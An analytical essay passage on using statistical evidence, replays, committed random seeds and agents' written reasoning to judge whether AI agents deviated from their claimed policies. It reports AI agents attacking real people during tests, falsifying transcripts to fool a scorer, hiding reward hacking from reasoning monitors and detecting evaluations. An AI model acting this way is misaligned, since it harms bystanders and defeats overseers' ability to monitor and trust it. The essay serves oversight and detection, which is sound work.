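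Sometimes neither the copy nor the operator made the relevant choice. A developer may release an update that changes its model's preferences, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fining an operator would encourage it to test updates before installing them, but would put only indirect pressure on the developer. The developer's conduct affects the logs of many operators at once, so figures that from one operator's point of view are only about other people's agents can be good evidence about the developer.

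### Penalties when everyone knows that nobody deviated

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, and in their answer a penalty does not imply guilt. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) considers an employer who can't see how hard an employee works, only a result that also depends on luck. The employee has no reason to work hard unless pay depends on the result, but then a diligent employee will sometimes lose money through bad luck.

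Suppose the employee can either work or slack. Write L for the likelihood ratio of the observed result, treating slacking as the alternative policy and working as the claimed one. In the standard version of the model, the best contract satisfies

1/u′(pay) = λ + μ(1 − L)

Here u′(pay) is the value to the employee of one more dollar, which falls as pay rises. The constants λ and μ are set so that the employee accepts the job and prefers working to slacking. Pay therefore falls as L rises. The formula does not include the prior probability of slacking. If L is 1, as it is for the fleet count, the last term is zero and the result has no effect on pay.

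The employer designed the contract so that the employee would work, and has every reason to think that the employee did. The employee still earns less after a bad result, even though the employer's belief hasn't changed.

Edward Green and Robert Porter found the same pattern among firms in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Members of a cartel agree to restrict output to keep prices high. They can't see what the others produce, only the market price, which falls if somebody cheats but also if demand is weak. In the model, whenever the price drops below a certain level, all the firms abandon the agreement for a fixed period and compete, which costs them all money. This threat makes cheating unprofitable, so nobody cheats. Every firm can work this out, so they all know that weak demand caused the low price. They start the price war anyway, because if they overlooked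 low prices, somebody would cheat.

A customer could use this mechanism with a purchasing agent. Suppose supplier B offers the operator $10,000 to install the alternative policy for 100 orders, and the operator's contract with the customer requires it to pay the customer $12,000 if B receives 21 or more of them. An operator that accepts the offer can expect to pay about $11,800 and lose about $1,800 overall. A compliant operator can expect to pay about $10. The customer can therefore predict that the operator will refuse the offer.

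Then a log arrives with 22 picks of B. The likelihood ratio is 96, but the prior probability of deviation is zero, so the probability of deviation given the log is also zero. The customer knows this was bad luck but still collects the $12,000. If the customer waived the payment whenever it believed the operator was innocent, it would always waive it, and the operator could take B's money without risk. Real customers are never this certain, but the same reasoning applies when deviation is very rare.

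As a penalty deters more deviation, innocent parties make up a larger share of those penalized. If it deters all deviation, everyone penalized is innocent. A court that imposed the penalty only when deviation was more likely than not would therefore refuse to impose it when the threat had succeeded.

A sanction can therefore be justified without a finding of guilt. That doesn't permit a court to convict someone it believes innocent in order to deter others. A standard objection to purely utilitarian theories of punishment is that they would allow such convictions, in which the court would be lying about the person's guilt. The contract avoids this problem because it involves no accusation. It requires a payment when a count reaches 21, much as a courier might refund the postage on a late parcel without asking whose fault the delay was. Unlike someone who receives an unexpected verdict, the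 operator also agreed to the rule in advance and could have charged a slightly higher price to cover the risk.

If the customer checks the log after every order and collects as soon as the likelihood ratio reaches 20, the guarantee that Gauthier and colleagues use limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, so a compliant operator's expected cost could be as high as $600. A penalty set to deter one alternative policy may leave a milder deviation profitable. Suppose B pays in proportion to the extra orders, and the operator raises B's share to only 15 percent. The operator earns about $2,500, but the expected penalty is roughly $800 because B reaches 21 orders only about 7 percent of the time. To deter this, the customer would need to raise the penalty to about $38,000 or lower the threshold.

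### Autonomy and equal risk

Incentives explain why a legal system might be worse if it relied on bare statistics, but they don't explain why the accused seems to have a personal grievance. If a court fines John because of what the crowd did, he probably won't complain that it has weakened deterrence. Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil made this objection, and Enoch and Spectre accept in *Statistical Resentment* that it is plausible.

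One explanation appeals to autonomy. David Wasserman argued in the early 1990s that the law should treat defendants as free to act differently from the people around them and from how they acted in the past. A court that concludes that A climbed the fence because most spectators did ignores A's ability to be an exception. Amit Pundik reconsidered the argument in 2008. As Enoch and Fisher summarize his view, statistics threaten autonomy because of what a court has to assume about people to infer one person's behaviour from statistics.

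This is more convincing for Gatecrasher than for Blue Bus, where the statistic concerns bus ownership rather than anyone's choices. Enoch and Spectre also object to concluding that a particular child is good at mathematics because children of Asian descent do better on average, even though being good at mathematics isn't an exercise of autonomy.

The argument also has little force for the copy in the Fleet Case. Somebody else decided which policy to install, so inferring the policy from the fleet share doesn't overlook any decision the copy made. Even in the Log Case, the accuser treats the agent as a set of fixed probabilities, which might insult a human buyer but literally describes a stochastic policy. The argument has more force for an operator, because the people who run it can decide to be honest in a dishonest industry. Wasserman objected to inferences like "Most operators alter their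 agents, so this one did."

Di Bello and O'Neil give a different explanation in *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions* (2020). They argue that innocent defendants facing similar charges have a right not to bear unequal risks of mistaken conviction. Using evidence that somebody fits the profile of a typical offender violates this right, because it raises the risk only for innocent people who fit the profile. An eyewitness or a trace at the scene can also incriminate an innocent person, but that risk doesn't depend on belonging to a suspicious group.

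By this standard, the Fleet Case is about as unfair as it could be. A compliant copy in this fleet is certain to be condemned if the accuser charges it, while one in a fleet with few altered copies runs no risk. Log evidence is much fairer if the accuser uses the same likelihood threshold for everyone, because every compliant agent with this claimed policy then faces the same 0.08 percent risk after 100 choices.

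Using a prior brings some of the inequality back. If the accuser requires a 90 percent probability of deviation and starts from a 10 percent prior, an agent has to pick B at least 22 times to be accused, which a compliant agent does in about 0.03 percent of logs. In a fleet where 91 percent of copies are altered, 19 picks are enough, and a compliant copy has about a 0.46 percent chance of making that many. It is about fifteen times as likely to be wrongly accused, purely because more of the other copies are altered. That is a reason to prefer a fixed likelihood threshold, as Sullivan does, although ignoring priors leads to more mistakes overall. An honest operator whose competitors mostly cheat could reasonably complain about the extra risk. A compliant copy could make the same complaint only if a false accusation is bad for it.

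### Resentment

In Enoch and Spectre's main example, almost everyone at your workplace speaks ill of colleagues behind their backs, and you have no other evidence about one particular colleague. It would be ridiculous to resent her for badmouthing you, though you could resent her if a reliable friend told you she had done it, even if the friend is sometimes wrong.

Enoch and Spectre doubt that the common objection, that resenting her on statistics alone fails to treat her as an individual, explains much. You have to rely on some evidence, and you would be resenting her for what you think she said, not for belonging to a group. They also don't think the problem is that a false accusation is serious enough to require stronger evidence, because the statistics might meet the higher standard and the same problem arises with praise. Even if most analytic philosophers have the courage to speak truth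 to power, that doesn't justify admiring a particular one for it.

They also don't think their incentive argument obviously extends to resentment, and they suspect the full explanation is somewhat messy. But their examples show that much depends on what we are judging and what we do about it. A doctor should rely on statistics for a diagnosis if there is nothing better. It is fine to buy an Asian car because Asian cars tend to be fuel-efficient, but wrong to choose a classmate for a maths project on similar grounds.

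An ordinary software copy is more like the car. If 91 of 100 copies are altered, replacing them all may be wasteful, but it insults nobody. Resenting a copy would be out of place even if we were certain it was altered, because as far as anyone knows it hasn't done anything yet. Enoch and Spectre think it is a mistake to resent people for things they haven't yet done, however good the evidence that they will.

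Resenting an operator can be appropriate, and a log is much better grounds for it than an industry average. Enoch and Spectre contrast a gene whose carriers nearly all badmouth their friends with DNA left at a crime scene. They think you couldn't resent somebody merely for having the gene, but that resentment based on a DNA match may be acceptable. A high rate of cheating among operators is like the gene, while the log is closer to the crime-scene DNA, because the conduct in question would have left it.

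Some people think that AI agents may have interests of their own, or will have them soon. If so, fairness about risk is the first of these concerns that would apply to a copy, since it requires only that a mistake could harm the accused. The argument from autonomy would also require that the copy could depart from its installed policy, and resentment would make sense only if the copy could be responsible for what it did. Anyone unsure about this should probably worry less about the finding than about what is done to the copy afterward. Pausing the copy to inspect it is easy to reverse if the accusation proves false, but deleting it may not be.

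### The injured party

These objections concern the accused, but Ross points out in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps* that refusing to rely on statistics can also be unjust to the person who was harmed. If courts never accept bare statistics, anyone whose injury leaves no other evidence is bound to lose. Shaviro had similarly argued that in Blue Bus a verdict for the company is more likely to be unjust than one for the claimant.

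Ross's main example is asbestos. Many workers in construction and shipbuilding developed mesothelioma, a painful and usually fatal disease, after several employers had negligently exposed them to the dust. According to a medical theory popular at the time, a single fibre could cause the disease, so one employer was responsible but nobody could find out which. The workers could prove that they were ill and that each employer had breached a duty of care to them, but not that they would have stayed healthy if a particular employer had been careful. Under the ordinary rule, they would all have lost to large and profitable companies that had shown little concern for their safety. Starting with *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* in 2002, British courts made exceptions that let such workers recover damages from an employer that had materially increased their risk.

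Ross limits the argument to civil cases and thinks it should make us reconsider Blue Bus. The asbestos cases are stronger because every employer had been negligent and only causation was in doubt. Suppose 100 different firms each own one copy of a purchasing agent, and 91 of them carelessly installed an altered policy. A customer loses money to one of the copies, and nobody can tell which firm owned it or which firms were careless. The customer has a serious complaint, but so would a firm that had to pay without having installed the altered policy. This conflict doesn't arise if one operator owns all 100 copies, since it can pay without a finding against any particular copy.

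## Replays, fixed random seeds and written reasoning as further evidence

An investigator can come fairly close to recreating an AI agent's action by copying the software, restoring the situation it was in and running it many times to see how often it does the same thing. Nobody can do this with a bus accident. The operator may also have kept the random numbers used in each choice, and many agents write out their reasoning before they act.

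### Running the agent again

In a replay, an investigator restores a situation from the log and samples the agent's next action many times. The share of samples containing a given action estimates its probability. Suppose the accuser in the Log Case takes a copy known to be compliant and samples it ten times in each of the 100 logged situations. These 1,000 samples estimate the rate at which a compliant agent picks supplier B, with a standard error of about one percentage point. Ordinary trial runs would be as precise, but the replay measures the rate at the prices and page layouts that the accused agent faced.

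Sampling the accused agent is more direct. If it picks B in about 300 of 1,000 samples, it is not running the claimed policy now, though someone may have changed it since the purchases. A real accuser could also run the copy in the Fleet Case to produce a log for it. If the altered policy is the one from the Log Case, ten picks of B in 100 trial purchases would reduce the probability of alteration from 91 percent to about one in 11,000.

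The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used replays to investigate an incident in its own testing. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in 2026 with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

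Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, restored the model to the point where it was about to submit the code. They gave it a summary of its earlier work, of the kind long-running agents use when the full record no longer fits in memory. A simulator with no internet access responded to its commands. The researchers then edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

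Edited replays can therefore show which information affects an agent's conduct, more directly than any investigator could with a human suspect. Here the evidence that the maintainer was real made no visible difference, while an explicit prohibition mostly worked. How well it worked is uncertain, since 3 attacks in 25 samples are compatible with a true attack rate of about 3 to 31 percent.

The estimated probability also depends on where the replay starts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 original runs, or 21 percent. When replayed from just before one attack, it always went ahead. The original runs are the better guide to how prone the model is to such conduct, and the replays are the better guide to whether it would have turned back. An accuser could easily confuse the two. If she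 replays a purchasing agent from just after it opens B's order form, it will probably buy from B nearly every time, whichever policy it is running.

A replay is good evidence about an agent's policy. On Thomson's account it is individualized, because one policy would explain both the original picks and the replayed ones. It is also sensitive, because a compliant agent would have produced different samples. But it does little to show whether a given customer's order would have gone to B anyway, and a longer log has the same limitation. In the UK AISI incident, the transcripts had already established what Mythos 5 did. Without them, frequent attacks in replays would have been more like evidence of bad character.

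An agent may also misbehave more than it otherwise would if it thinks its surroundings are fake, or less if it suspects that its conduct is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the replays because it was too aware of the simulation. In a separate set of 100 invented scenarios, it stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often than Mythos 5 in those scenarios, but they also suspected an alignment test more often, so the researchers couldn't tell how much the models had really improved.

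### Committing to the random numbers

Recorded random numbers can settle what a replay leaves open, provided that nobody chose the numbers afterwards to fit the log. An operator can rule this out by committing to them before the first purchase. Software usually generates its random numbers from a single starting value, called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. The operator commits by publishing a cryptographic hash of the seed, a short code that anyone can calculate from the seed. Finding a second seed with the same hash is practically impossible. After the purchases, the operator reveals the seed, and the accuser checks it against the hash and recalculates every draw.

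Suppose each purchase uses one draw between 0 and 1. The claimed policy buys from B if the draw is below 0.10, and the alternative policy does so if it is below 0.30. Three purchases might look like this:

| Purchase | Draw | Claimed policy requires | Alternative policy requires | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | another supplier | another supplier | another supplier |
| 2 | 0.07 | B | B | B |
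| 3 | 0.21 | another supplier | B | B |

The count alone, two picks of B in three purchases, has a likelihood ratio of 7, which raises a 10 percent prior to 44 percent. But the accuser also knows the random draws, and given those, the third purchase contradicts the claimed policy outright. Chance can't explain this, because chance affected the agent only through the draws. If the agent complied, somebody must have made a mistake or altered a record. The accusation therefore has normic support, which the count alone didn't give it.

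The draws also show which customers have grounds for complaint. The third order would have gone elsewhere under the claimed policy, but the second would have gone to B anyway. If the agent in the Log Case deviated, the draws would show that the claimed policy also required about seven of the 22 purchases from B but not the other fifteen or so. If it complied, all 22 draws would be below 0.10. An altered agent would have a one in 31 billion chance of producing that result, so the operator could clear a compliant agent.

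Small deviations also become much easier to catch. An agent that picks B 11 percent of the time instead of 10 will make a choice that doesn't match its random draw about once in 100 purchases. The likelihood test described earlier, with a threshold of 20, would need roughly 5,500 purchases to detect the same change.

An operator that chooses its own seed can still cheat. About one seed in 3,200 produces 22 or more draws below 0.10 in the first 100 purchases. An operator paid by B could try seeds until it found one of these, publish its hash and then follow the claimed policy exactly. To prevent this, the customer can supply a second number after seeing the hash, and the software can generate the draws from the seed and this number together.

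The check also shows only that a particular program ran. In the UK AISI incident, nobody had swapped Mythos 5 for another model, so rerunning it with the same inputs and random numbers should have reproduced the attack without any mismatch. Committed seeds are useful for checking a claim such as "this model, with these settings, makes the purchases", but they are little help in checking a promise that the agent will stay within its instructions, unless somebody has turned that promise into an exact rule.

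### When two machines disagree

Computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. Different chips add in different orders, and even one chip may change its order depending on how many requests it is handling. Suppose the operator's machine calculates the probability of B as 0.101 and the accuser's as 0.100. One draw in 1,000 will fall between the two, and over 100 purchases there is almost a 10 percent chance of at least one innocent mismatch.

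Rounding can't explain a draw of 0.21, though. The accuser can ignore any mismatch within 0.005 of the boundary and lose very little evidence, since the alternative policy would still contradict the draws in 19.5 percent of purchases.

Language models are harder to check because they choose tokens one at a time, and one changed token can alter everything after it. In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab put the same question to a model 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. When the company's engineers rewrote the calculations so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected the rounding, all 1,000 answers were the same. An operator that wants checkable logs could do this, though the model would run more slowly.

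A checker can also stop small differences from accumulating by feeding the recorded text back into a trusted copy of the model and checking, at each token, what the copy would have chosen given the recorded text so far and the same seed. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues proposed such a method, Token-DiFR, which scores how far the recorded tokens depart from the copy's choices. They tested it on compressed models, which a dishonest provider might use to save computing power. With 300 tokens of output, a compressed model scored as more suspicious than an honest one in over 99.9 percent of comparisons.

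That figure doesn't give the false-alarm rate at any particular threshold, which an accuser would still have to measure. So for a language model on ordinary hardware, a mismatch is usually statistical evidence, like the count of purchases, rather than a strict contradiction. But a large mismatch can be far stronger evidence than that count, and it concerns one identifiable choice.

### What the agent wrote

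An agent's written reasoning can also provide evidence about a particular act. If the agent wrote, before placing a customer's order, that B was more expensive but nobody would review the purchase, she has evidence about her own order, and perhaps about the agent's motive. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, found that a second model that read such reasoning could be far more effective at catching cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only actions and outputs.

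Investigators relied on agents' written reasoning after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, drew on about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from a board the agents had improvised to communicate. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored and were less interested in stealing the answers, which a count of break-ins could not have shown. It also found that some agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

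However, some of the agents had tampered with their transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them. They found a way to run one command while appearing to run another. Roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained such falsifications, all on a small scale. There was also far too much text for people to read, so METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

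An agent's written reasoning can misstate why it acted, even if nobody has falsified the text. During the UK AISI incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as invented characters in the exercise. A sincere mistake of that kind might excuse a human defendant. But in the replays, as evidence accumulated that the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to say when asked that an attack would harm a real person, and no less likely to attack. It also had poor grounds for doubting that the maintainer was a real person. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers who use such assistants also keep these files. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and acknowledge that they relied heavily on text from the models they were investigating.

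If an agent wrote nothing incriminating in its reasoning, that is some evidence of compliance, but how much depends on its training. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, analyses a small training run, not used for any product, that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reproduces the results. Signs of reward hacking (taking shortcuts to score well without doing the task properly) became 26 percent more common in the model's solutions, while words associated with it became 61 percent rarer in its reasoning. A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement while the conduct got worse. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent during the run. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model went on mentioning shortcuts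 about as often as before.

Suppose the same percentages applied to the agent in the Log Case, and that a compliant agent would never write about deviating. At the first rate, finding no mention of deviation in the reasoning has a likelihood ratio of 0.112, which reduces the probability of deviation from 91 percent to 54 percent. At the second, the probability falls only to 80 percent. An accuser outside the company would rarely know which rate to use. This problem may get worse with newer models, since UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

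### Rules for the record, and who holds it

American evidence law has no settled rule specifically for such material. Under proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, machine output offered without an expert witness would have to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony if a human giving the same evidence would have to qualify as an expert. The rule would cover a program's conclusion that an agent had deviated, but probably not a plain list of purchases. According to ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, the proposal was still unsettled at the end of August 2026, and the advisory committee was due to return to it that autumn. Even if the rule takes effect, it will govern only admissibility and won't determine how much evidence is enough.

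A court also needs somebody to have kept the record. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging by AI systems, entered its final draft ballot on 28 August 2026. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically and their users to keep the logs for at least six months. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. An ordinary purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk. ComplexDiscovery points out that engineers decide what to log long before any dispute, usually with cost and debugging in mind. Recording one request in 100 may be sensible engineering, but it would leave the accuser in the Log Case with a record of about one purchase. If the log omits the model version, nobody can be sure of replaying the right agent.

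The accused agent, or the company that built its model, usually holds whatever evidence of this kind exists. The Decoder reports METR's view that outside investigators need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour and see complete transcripts. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI decided which dates were in scope and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR stated that nothing important to the conclusions had been removed beyond what the report noted.

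A company can also miss evidence without hiding it. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and disclosed three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and that the company found this set only while assembling material to share with METR.

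An accuser may be unable to obtain such evidence in court. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a "Catch-22" in which a party can't justify its request for evidence without first seeing some of that evidence. Defendants in 24 proceedings sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that calculates likelihood ratios from DNA samples, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. One court that did order it, in New Jersey in 2021, had heard that experts who examined the code of a similar program, FST, found that it left out some of the DNA data. FST's documentation didn't mention this omission, which was later found to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

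Reading a program's code is not enough to find its error rate. Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, argue that the defence should be able to run such a program on its own choice of inputs resembling the case. An operator accused on a likelihood ratio of 96 could reasonably ask for the same, for example to see what the ratio would be with the page layout its agent actually faced.

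The accuser may not need access to the model itself. Cen and colleagues suggest that one kind of access can often replace another, so permission to query a model, with enough computing power and the relevant logs, may yield much the same information. An operator could let a neutral expert put the 100 logged situations to its agent a few thousand times without handing over any code. That would settle most disputes about the agent's present policy, as long as the operator doesn't substitute a different model, which the expert could check with a committed seed.
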